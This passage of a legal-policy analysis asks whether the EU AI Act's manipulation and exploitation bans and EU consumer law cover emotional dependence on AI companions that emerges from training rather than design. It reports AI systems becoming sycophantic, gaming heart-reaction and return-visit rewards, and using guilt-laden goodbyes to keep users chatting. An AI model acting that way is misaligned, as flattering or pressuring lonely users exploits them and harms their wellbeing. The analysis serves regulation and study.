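# Can manipulation and vulnerability-exploitation rules reach dependence on AI that no one designed?

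## How dependence can arise without a designer, and what the law asks about intent

An AI companion is a chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, that a company offers or people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also become companions, often gradually. Goutbeek (2026), in the European Policy Centre discussion paper *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, notes that many people who end up treating a chatbot as a friend or therapist started with ordinary productivity tasks. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship, while 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used them for emotional support or advice.

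Some users come to depend on an AI system in a way that damages their lives. This can result from how the company optimised the system, even if nobody there planned or sought it. Three bodies of law might apply: the EU AI Act, which bans certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI; consumer law on unfair practices and dark patterns (interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make); and newer laws that protect children and users of companion chatbots. But manipulation normally implies a manipulator. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that influence emerging from a system's automated behaviour is hard to classify under philosophical accounts that define manipulation by an intent to trick.

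### How a target produces affection

A company first trains a language model on a very large collection of text to predict text, then trains it further to answer in ways people want. The usual method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers, or a second model predicts their ratings, and an automatic procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers often combine several scores, such as those for correctness, safety and user approval, and the weight of each affects the result.

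The optimisation target is the measured quantity that training or product testing is set up to increase, such as ratings, minutes per session, or the share of users who return the next day. Nobody has to specify the behaviour that will increase it. The procedure generates variations, scores them and reinforces those that score well, whatever they contain.

People tend to rate agreement and praise highly, so models trained on their ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that they agree with and flatter users more than is accurate or good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT very sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, the new score weakened the influence of the main score,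 which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Simulated affection can arise the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained versions of the company's assistant to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They built a model to predict which answers would get a heart and rewarded the assistant for high predictions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, and the largest gains across the test came in role-play, relationship support and companionable chat. That version's tone turned bubbly, and it began saying "bye" for no reason. The word appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. Users in the training data often left a heart as they signed off, so messages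 containing "bye" had collected hearts at twice the average rate.

That assistant ended conversations too early, rather than prolonging them, because of the target it was trained on. Han and colleagues name continued conversation and next-day return as other signals a developer could use, and those would reward different habits. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, since people who are already attached may talk longer anyway. The evidence on goodbyes is more direct. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which all five companion platforms used guilt appeals or similar tactics when users tried to leave, and the tactics raised engagement. Training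 for longer conversations would preserve such tactics whether a person wrote them or earlier training favoured them.

Return visits are harder to train on directly, because so much besides the last answer affects whether someone comes back. They can still influence which model is released through product testing. A company typically tries several candidate versions on samples of users (an A/B test) and releases the one with the best results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the April 2025 version won its test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends attention to return visits by arguing that they show the product is useful enough to come back to. They often do, but visits from people who can't stay away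 are counted in the same way.

Averages make this even harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use an assistant and 400 return the next day. A new version tells people that it missed them. This makes no difference to 950 users, and 380 of them return as before. The other 50 are lonely, and 35 of them now return instead of 20. The company sees a modest rise in the return rate, from 40% to 41.5%, but not that all of it came from 50 people. The assistant also doesn't have to say the phrase to everyone. Language models respond to context, so if the phrase brings users back only when they have mentioned being alone, training can restrict it to those conversations, and a cheerful tester may never see it.

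Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI system's use of social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no adversary to guard against. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, attribute the problem to the short time horizon of user ratings, which capture comfort within seconds but miss a weakened tolerance for human relationships that takes months to develop. They do not claim that training is the only cause of such harm. Experiments on training and trials with people provide evidence on how much of the harm training explains.

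### What counts as dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system for comfort or company that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces or harms other parts of life. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found inconsistent terms and questionnaires that often measured something other than what the study set out to define. The definition used here is fairly strict because it requires both difficulty cutting back and displacement of or harm to other parts of life. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, for example, requires only impaired control or harm to a person's functioning.

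Attachment to a chatbot is not enough to count as dependence. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes two hypothetical users. The first feels close to a companion chatbot and grieves when the company changes it, but can put it aside and keeps up with daily life. The second repeatedly stays in the conversation despite having other goals that matter to them. Only the second might count as dependent, although the first may be just as fond of the chatbot.

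Frequency of use is also a poor guide to dependence. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), people who used chatbots several times a day scored higher than less-than-daily users on instrumental dependency (needing the tool for tasks) but not on relationship dependency, though both rose with a finer measure of frequency. Useful reliance can be heavy and even intimate. The classification rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, exclude gratitude, reliance on AI for tasks, and the disclosure of trauma or family conflict, unless the user also shows an emotional need for the system.

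Nguyen and colleagues classify reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, regardless of its amount. They record harm separately because overreliance and harm can each occur without the other. In the companion conversations they coded, behaviours related to overreliance appeared in six times as many conversations as observable harm did. A lawyer who treated every such behaviour as an injury would therefore greatly overcount injuries.

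Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that research had not shown the impaired control, distress and loss of functioning that would justify speaking of "ChatGPT addiction", and they warn against treating ordinary habits as illness. Their point about diagnosis seems right, and most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed were one-off surveys, which can't establish causation. The diagnostic question matters less to a regulator, who has to show harm or distorted behaviour and can do so without an agreed disorder.

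Companions also help people. Goutbeek cites clinical trials in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list, and evidence that time with a companion reduces self-reported loneliness while gaming and scrolling do not. Some users rehearse difficult conversations with a chatbot before having them with people. The effect depends a lot on whether the companion replaces an evening with friends or an evening alone. These benefits complicate any legal rule, because the warmth that comforts some users is often the same behaviour that makes others dependent.

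### What the law may ask about the company's mind

The mental element of a rule is what the company must have intended, known or been able to foresee before it can be held liable. It concerns the people who run the system, and a regulator can usually set aside the separate dispute over whether a chatbot can have intentions of its own. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes how criminal law grades blame by the strength of the intent. Civil and regulatory rules use a similar range of mental states.

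The owner of a factory whose waste kills the fish downstream acts with purpose if the owner wants to kill them. An owner who does not care about the fish, but has read reports that the waste kills them and keeps discharging it, acts with knowledge. Under a foreseeability standard, the core of negligence, neither state of mind is necessary. A court asks whether a reasonable owner would have seen the danger and taken precautions, so an honest failure to think of it is no defence. A rule may also have no mental element. An effect test depends only on what the practice does or is likely to do, so it is met if the fish die or are very likely to.

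Unplanned dependence is hardest to reach under rules that require proof of purpose. Goutbeek argues this about the AI Act, which bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques, because intent is difficult to prove when the behaviour emerged from training. The same ban also covers practices by their effect, so how far the word "purposefully" limits it is open to interpretation.

### From the practice to the harm

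Most of the relevant rules share three elements. A practice, meaning something the system or its interface does, distorts behaviour so that people act as they otherwise would not, and the distorted behaviour leads to harm. Each of the two causal links needs its own proof. An experiment might show that guilt-laden goodbyes keep people chatting for longer without showing that the extra time hurt anyone.

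The second link is especially open to the objection that the trouble came first. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often precedes strong attachment to an AI system, so a lonely, dependent user may have been lonely before becoming dependent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses the same problem in the case of a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot called Eliza. His death is difficult to attribute to the chatbot alone because he was already in despair.

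Dependence covers two parts of this chain, the distortion of behaviour (being unable to stop) and the harm (losing sleep or friends). Some newer rules shorten the chain for this reason. For example, the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act targets features "likely to create emotional dependencies" in children (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

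### One assistant, three providers

A provider might tune a general assistant on ratings and return visits. Over several updates, the assistant might start telling lonely users that it missed them, and asking one more question or sounding hurt when they say goodnight, even though no employee wrote these lines. The example is plausible, since *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a review of companion apps, found messages that express concern when the user has been away.

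In version A the provider does not know about the pattern. In version B the provider has seen the pattern in its monitoring data and does nothing. In version C it has seen the same data and decides to keep the pattern because retention, the share of users who stay with the product, has risen.

| | Purpose | Knowledge | Foreseeability | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unaware | No | No | Depends on what a careful provider would have checked | Open |
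| B: aware, does nothing | Hard to show | Of the practice, yes; of harm, only if monitoring covered it | Very likely | Open |
| C: keeps it for retention | Of the practice and the extra visits, yes; of harm, doubtful | As in B | Very likely | Open |

The last column is the same throughout because an effect test depends on what happens to users, and the three assistants behave identically.

It may be true that no one designed the dependence in A. The provider chose the target and wanted people to come back, but that is different from wanting lonely people to feel guilty at bedtime. The open question in A is whether the harm was foreseeable, and the answer depends on the date. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that publicly reported cases have already made such harms reasonably foreseeable. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warned that models "(or their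 creators)" might have incentives to exploit users' emotions. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A provider that tunes on return visits in late 2026 and never checks what happens to its lonely users has a much weaker excuse than one that did the same in 2022.

In B, the statement is still accurate about how the behaviour began, but it is no longer an adequate answer, because the provider can switch the behaviour off and is allowing it for every further week it continues. What counts as knowing will be contested. OpenAI's April 2025 release falls somewhere between A and B. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. A tester's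 unease is weaker evidence of knowledge than a chart showing that lonely users stay up later.

In C, training produced the behaviour and the provider chose to keep it. The provider can still say that it wanted retention and never wanted anyone to become dependent. That defence has some force if the rule requires an intention to harm, but very little if the rule requires only an intention to change what users do, because the provider kept the pattern for the extra visits.

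Neither a user nor a researcher testing the assistant from outside could tell which of the three providers they were dealing with. The evidence that distinguishes the providers is in their monitoring results, internal messages and launch decisions.

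## The EU AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU prohibits. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They bind providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use the systems professionally. They cover general assistants as well as dedicated companion apps.

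Neither point mentions chatbots or dependence, so a regulator has to fit a case of dependence into these elements:

| Element | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | The same |
| Method | The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
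| Distortion | The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to decide in an informed way, so that they decide differently | The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
| Harm | The distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same |

The regulator must show every element in a column, as well as a plausible causal link from the method to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, treats the causal link as a separate condition and considers the overall threshold high.

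The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the most detailed interpretation of the bans two days after they took effect. Its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines carry weight, partly because the Commission now enforces some of the bans itself.

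The conduct element is easy to prove for any chatbot offered in the EU. Laboratory research falls outside the Act, so a company may experiment with manipulative techniques before release. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an A/B test on ordinary users would probably count as use.

### Does "purposefully" require a person with a purpose?

Subliminal techniques are the least promising of the methods in point (a). Most of the European Commission's examples are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, although one is a system that alters users' sense of time and so causes "impatience and dependence". Goutbeek points out that people talking to an AI companion are fully conscious of the conversation, even if they don't notice its cumulative effect. A regulator would therefore probably rely on the parts of point (a) that cover manipulative or deceptive techniques.

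Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban on those methods to cases where people notice an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it. This fits a user who knows that the assistant's sad goodbye is a trick and stays for another hour anyway.

The word "purposefully" is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban to dependence that no one designed. Goutbeek reads it as requiring proof of intent, which is the natural reading. If an AI system says "I missed you" only because the phrase scored well in training, it is hard to say whose purpose the phrase served.

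The European Commission, by contrast, defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. It applies the ban even to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the Commission, a system may pick up manipulation from training data that contain many examples of it, or manipulation may be a way to game reinforcement learning from human feedback. An example of the second would be an assistant that tells lonely users it missed them, because such messages earned good ratings.

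The Commission also accepts that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the system itself. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives, which need not be written down. A chatbot's optimisation target would be good evidence of such an objective, but not enough to prove it. An assistant can increase return visits by being useful, so a regulator would have to show that the chatbot increased them by impairing users' choices.

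The ban may cover deceptive techniques even when they are not purposeful. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, which covers false or misleading information with "the objective or the effect" of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. On that reading, the Act's word "purposefully" applies only to "manipulative" techniques, although the wording also allows it to apply to "deceptive" ones. A regulator could argue that a chatbot's statement "I missed you" is misleading because a chatbot typically does nothing between conversations that could count as missing anyone.

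The provider would answer that users know they are talking to a machine, and the Commission agrees that visible labelling reduces the risk of deception. The Commission also makes allowance for ordinary hallucinations, which are accidental false statements, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But if a system regularly claims to have feelings, mainly to lonely users, that looks much less accidental than a wrong date in a history answer.

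The European Commission reads the ban broadly but makes an exception. If manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely, the system is not using purposefully manipulative techniques. The Commission does not define "incidental". The term can't cover all behaviour the provider never asked for, because that would exempt the gamed feedback that the Commission has just included in the ban.

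It makes more sense to ask whether training favoured the behaviour because it raised the metric being optimised, or whether the behaviour only appears occasionally. If guilt-laden goodbyes became more common as a company trained its assistant for longer conversations, they would be a product of the training and hard to call incidental. Even incidental behaviour loses the exemption if harm was likely and the provider took no precautions.

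### Which reading fits the text better

Goutbeek's reading has support beyond the dictionary meaning of "purposefully". A court will want the word to have some meaning, and it would be redundant if every technique with a manipulative effect qualified. Recital 28 describes the prohibited practices as particularly harmful and abusive, which is a strange description of something nobody noticed. The bans also carry the Act's highest fines, and the European Commission instructs authorities to interpret the bans narrowly for that reason. A company facing such a fine could fairly object to a broad reading of an unclear word.

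The rest of the sentence supports the Commission's reading. Point (a) applies where the technique has the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, and those words would be pointless if every case required an intention to distort it. The drafting history also supports this reading. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques in systems intended to modify behaviour. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final version also covers distortion that is only an effect. The grammar is further support, because the subject of "deploys" in point (a) is the AI system, and the sentence does not mention the provider's state of mind.

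This argument has a gap, because "effect" describes the distortion and "purposefully" describes the technique. A court could accept that no one has to intend the distortion but still require a technique that someone aimed at users.

SciencesPo's law clinic, DIGILAW Clinique, and the European consumer group BEUC try to close the gap with product-safety law. Citing Boine's *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (2025), they tie "purposeful" to the product's intended use rather than the developer's intention. They claim that AI companions breach point (a) through their design. The link to intended use is easy to make for an app sold as a romantic partner but harder for a general assistant sold for homework and emails. It also fits poorly with the guidelines, in which the European Commission distinguishes a manipulative objective from a system's intended purpose because companies rarely put manipulation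 in the instructions for use.

On balance, the text supports the Commission's reading better than Goutbeek's on the most important point here, which is that the bans can apply even if nobody intended users to become dependent or come to harm. The text gives less support to the idea that the law requires no purpose at all.

A regulator could avoid relying on that idea by showing that the company trained the system to change what users do, for example to make them return more often, and that the system did so by manipulative means. The purpose would then come from the company's choice of target, even though the manipulation came from training. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether this is enough, perhaps after a referral from a national court or in a dispute over a fine.

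### What counts as distortion

Material distortion is a concept from EU consumer law. The technique must substantially reduce a person's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, not merely influence them. According to the European Commission, an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Few users could know that an assistant's hurt tone when they say goodnight became common because it keeps people talking.

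The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to refuse. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Both "come back any time" and a claim that the assistant will be lonely all night might bring more users back, but the first is lawful persuasion and the second probably isn't. Recital 29 also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising, so wanting customers to return is not suspect in itself.

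Point (a) requires a decision that the person would otherwise not have taken. This requirement suits a purchase better than dependence, which builds up through hundreds of small choices to send one more message. The European Commission widens the wording to include behaving differently, and notes that harm from addiction-like behaviour may take time to appear. A regulator would still do well to identify particular decisions, such as staying up after trying to say goodnight or abandoning an attempt to delete the app.

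On the Commission's reading, it is enough that the system is capable of causing the distortion, given scientific knowledge and what authorities know about its real-life effects, without proof that the distortion has already happened. This goes further than the Act's wording, because point (a) applies "reasonably likely" to the harm and not to the distortion. The Commission extends it to the distortion by analogy with consumer law. Evidence that some users did change their behaviour would make a case much stronger.

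Regulators usually assess how a system changes the behaviour of the average member of the group it affects, a test modelled on consumer law's average consumer. Where manipulation is highly personalised, or harms specific vulnerable groups, the Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals instead. Cases of dependence often require this second approach. In the invented example of 1,000 users, the new phrase made no difference to 950 of them, so an authority that looked only at the average user would conclude that the phrase had no effect.

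### When dependence becomes significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and lists several considerations for judging whether it is significant:

- the severity of the harm
- the context, including the existing state of affairs and the cumulative effect of repeated actions
- the scale and intensity of the harm, including how many people it affects
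- the vulnerability of those people
- how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible.

Brief and reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. Months of insomnia might qualify, especially alongside depression, but one bad night after a long conversation would not. The Commission gives addictive design, which can lead to insomnia, as an example of psychological harm. It acknowledges that psychological harm may build up unnoticed and is harder to measure than physical harm.

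The first draft of the Act named psychological harm, while the final text does not name any type of harm. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC conclude that the change widened the ban and did not exclude psychological harm, which seems right. They object to the threshold, which in their view allows manipulation until the damage becomes serious enough.

The European Commission illustrates the ban's threshold with two examples of companion apps. The first, an example of psychological harm under point (a), uses human-like features and emotional cues in a way that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to significant harms "such as suicidal behaviours". The second, which the Commission places outside the ban, has a human-like design that makes it more appealing and users more engaged, but it does not manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious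 harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". Since both apps have a human-like design, that feature alone cannot determine whether the ban applies.

These examples leave open whether dependence is a harm or only a step towards one. In the first app, dependence comes before the harm. In the second, it appears alongside serious harms in a list, as if it were one of them. But for children, the Commission names dependency on the service as a psychological harm.

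Emotional dependence in the strict sense already includes some damage to other parts of life. Whether the damage is significant depends on what the person has lost. A regulator will probably fail if it can show only that users are fond of a chatbot or talk to it for hours. Evidence of lost sleep, abandoned friendships and repeated failed attempts to stop would make a reasonable case, even if nobody has attempted suicide.

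### Foreseeable harm and precautions

When it assesses the link to harm, the European Commission considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent or reduce it. Suitable measures include explaining the system's capabilities and limits, giving users control over it, and following industry standards for safe development. Providers of general-purpose chatbots should build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards before release. The Commission also expects companies to monitor and update their systems while they are on the market.

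The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that its provider meant to support a healthy lifestyle. The chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as intense exercise without rest or water, and some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack. The Commission would apply the ban even though the provider intended none of this, because the chatbot can distort behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider failed to take suitable precautions.

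On this reading, point (a) is closer to a negligence standard than to a pure effect test, because a provider has a good defence if it could not have foreseen the harm or took reasonable steps to prevent it. Point (a) itself does not mention precautions. The nearest support is in recital 29, which concerns distortion caused by external factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

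The Commission illustrates external factors with a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider doesn't know about. Companies will surely use this example to argue that lonely users were already unhappy. That argument works if the loneliness alone explains the harm, but it is much weaker if the user told the assistant about being lonely and the assistant then made it harder for them to leave. A prior vulnerability can even strengthen the regulator's case, since the Commission treats vulnerability as a reason to consider the same harm more significant.

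### Children, older people and the lonely adult

Point (b) is easier to satisfy than point (a). It does not contain the word "purposefully", and it does not require an impaired ability to make informed decisions, because the European Commission assumes that the people point (b) protects already have less of that ability. Exploiting a vulnerability means objectively making use of it in a harmful way. But point (b) covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

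The Commission does not count loneliness as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely and point (b) is meant for groups such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic and religious minorities. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that AI companions target lonely and grieving people more than almost anyone else. They also worry about people with temporary disabilities, who may be in acute distress without meeting the definition of disability.

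Some lonely people can still qualify for protection under point (b) on other grounds. It protects older people whose age makes them more susceptible, and the European Commission recognises that companies may exploit the isolation many of them experience. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so a lonely user with a lasting psychiatric condition might also qualify. A lonely but healthy 35-year-old has to rely on point (a), which the Commission says may cover the exploitation of loneliness. Under point (a), the regulator again faces the argument about "purposefully".

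Children have the strongest protection. The Commission considers them particularly prone to forming attachments to AI systems and recommends a precautionary approach when the evidence is uncertain. Risks that are acceptable for adults will often be unacceptable for children.

In one of its examples, which comes very close to emotional dependence, a system with a human-like design simulates emotional responses when it talks to children. This can foster unhealthy attachment, manipulate how long they use it and distort their understanding of human relationships. The possible harms include anxiety, dependency on the service and poorer social development. The example does not depend on what the company intended.

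However, the Commission later describes this and similar examples as "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features", and contrasts them with legitimate efforts to win engagement. A provider whose system learned the behaviour in training would cite the word "deliberate" in its defence. That defence would probably be weak, because it would rest on one adjective in a non-binding document, and the Commission also states that point (b) does not necessarily require intent.

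The Commission's discussion of biased systems is a better guide to how a provider's knowledge matters. A system does not automatically exploit poor people if biased training data lead it to disadvantage them inadvertently. But the provider does exploit their vulnerability if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and does not correct it. If the same reasoning applies to dependence, a company can break the law by failing to correct a problem it has discovered.

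### The three providers under the bans

The assistant in the earlier example learned to tell lonely users it missed them and to sound hurt when they say goodnight. Suppose a regulator has good evidence that some of these users suffered significant harm as a result.

Version C, in which the provider saw the pattern and kept it because retention had risen, is the easiest to bring under point (a). Even Goutbeek's reading would find a human purpose here, because the provider chose to keep using a technique for its influence on users. The European Commission, referring to the recitals, does not require an intention to cause harm. The exception for incidental behaviour does not cover a company that deliberately kept the behaviour and did nothing about the risk.

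In version B the provider saw the pattern and did nothing. If the law requires intent, it is unclear whether the provider violated it, because tolerating a technique is different from aiming it at people. On the Commission's reading, the provider probably violated the law if significant harm was reasonably foreseeable from its data. If the users are children, the reasoning about biased systems also suggests that the provider is exploiting them.

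Version A, in which the provider is unaware of the pattern, falls outside the bans if the law requires intent. Under the guidelines, the outcome depends on what the provider did to find out. If it tested the assistant with simulated lonely users before release, followed up complaints and still missed a subtle effect, it can fairly claim to have taken suitable precautions. A provider that used return visits to tune the assistant and never checked who was returning or why cannot easily call the harm unforeseeable, since the Commission published its example of the dependency-inducing companion app in February 2025.

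The Commission's reading covers dependence that nobody designed, mostly when the provider was careless. In all three versions, though, the regulator has to prove the same harm and causal links. Proving them may well be harder than settling the dispute over "purposefully", particularly for adults whose dependence has deprived them of sleep and company but has not put them in hospital.

### The 2026 review and enforcement

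The Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May 2026. It drew on a consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than a tenth of which proposed further bans. Respondents' recurring concerns included addictive design, AI companions and chatbots for mental health support. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots should be on the Act's list of high-risk systems, which face stricter requirements, but the Commission found that most therapy chatbots did not fit any category on the list.

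The Commission answered that points (a) and (b) already cover the most harmful cases of addictive design, and may cover companions that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It promised to monitor both closely. The Commission was restating its own interpretation, which no enforcement had yet tested. Most member states also saw no need to change the list, largely because they had little experience of applying it.

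The Commission identified only one gap, which concerned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It concluded that neither point covers these systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The EU has since banned them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, while companions remain under observation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament each proposed the new ban during the negotiations.

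Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), three bodies share responsibility for the bans:

- The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines.
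- National authorities handle most other systems.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use.

The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the assistant and the model. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus, the same applies when two companies in the same corporate group make the system and the model. A national authority would normally oversee a small companion app that runs on an unrelated company's model. Two chatbots with identical goodbye messages could therefore face regulators with very different resources. The Commission warns that enforcement depends on member states equipping their authorities properly.

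Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report a suspected breach by a provider the Office supervises. A separate channel lets people who work with providers report in confidence. This confidential channel could matter more for unplanned dependence, since only insiders are likely to know whether a company resembles version A, B or C. The briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists inspections, information requests and periodic penalties among the AI Office's powers.

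The European Commission's guidelines give the maximum fine for breaching either ban as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) mentions a lower maximum of €15 million or 3% in its account of the AI Office's powers, but in the Act as adopted in 2024, that maximum applies to the separate duties of general-purpose model providers. A fine is unlikely to be the first step, because the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred initial tool for checking compliance.

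The European Commission reported in May 2026 that there was no practical experience with the bans, because the rules on enforcing them did not yet apply. Its August announcement that enforcement had started did not name any manipulation case. Any investigation begun since then would be at most four months old in early December 2026, so an authoritative ruling on what "purposefully" means is probably years away.

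The Act also requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice for this duty lists "harmful manipulation" as one of these risks. The duty applies even without proof that a particular user was harmed. Goutbeek notes that the code covers influence that builds up over many messages and that people cannot reasonably detect. But its text focuses on actors who use AI to persuade or deceive others, and he would like it to clearly cover systems that manipulate their own users. The code also applies only to models above a threshold of computing power, and people were forming intense attachments to chatbots long before any model reached it.

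## Consumer law on unfair practices and dark patterns

A consumer regulator in the EU has less to prove than an authority enforcing the AI Act's bans. It does not have to show significant harm or intention. But legislators wrote consumer law with advertising and sales in mind, so it is less obvious that the law covers a chatbot that sounds hurt when someone says goodnight.

### What makes a practice unfair in the EU

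The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers every trader that targets consumers in the EU, including traders based elsewhere, and it applies before, during and after a sale. National authorities and courts enforce it. They can find a practice unfair on any of four grounds:

| Ground | Conduct | Effect on the consumer |
|---|---|---|
| General clause (Article 5) | Falls short of professional diligence | Materially distorts economic behaviour, or is likely to |
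| Misleading practice (Articles 6 and 7) | Deceives, or hides important information | Leads to a transactional decision the consumer would not otherwise take, or is likely to |
| Aggressive practice (Articles 8 and 9) | Uses harassment, coercion or undue influence | Significantly impairs freedom of choice and so leads to such a decision, or is likely to |
| Blacklist (Annex I) | Matches a listed practice | No proof needed |

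Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in its line of business, judged by honest market practice and good faith. The AI industry has few settled practices against which to judge a company. However, OpenAI's public account of its sycophantic update in 2025 makes it harder for a competitor to defend releasing a model without testing it for sycophancy. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC wants professional diligence to include fairness "by design and by default".

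A commercial practice can be aggressive without threats if it involves undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. In Orange Polska (C-628/17, 2019), a phone company's courier waited while customers signed their contracts. The Court of Justice held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier's conduct made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking about the decision. An AI companion that tries to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye fits that description fairly well. Its provider also has power over an attached user, because it stores months of the user's confidences and can change or withdraw the companion at any time.

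The blacklist, which covers practices that are unfair in all circumstances, is less useful. One entry prohibits traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. An AI companion that says it will be lonely all night makes a similar appeal to guilt, but it doesn't mention a livelihood, and authorities can't extend the list to similar practices.

Article 11 is the most important provision for dependence that no one designed. It requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. The Court of Justice applied this strictly in UPC Magyarország (C-388/13, 2015). A Hungarian cable television customer asked UPC which period his invoice covered so that he could time his cancellation. UPC gave him an end date a month too late, and he paid two providers at once. UPC pleaded a clerical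 error that affected one person. The Court held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, whether or not the error was deliberate and even if the customer could have found the right date himself.

The general clause is less strict because a lack of professional diligence resembles negligence, so a provider that took every reasonable precaution may not have breached it. But the Court does not require a separate breach of diligence once a practice is misleading, and the word "diligence" does not appear in the text on aggressive practices either. A regulator facing a careful provider would therefore do better to argue that the chatbot misled or pressured its users.

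### Is a chatbot's reply a commercial practice?

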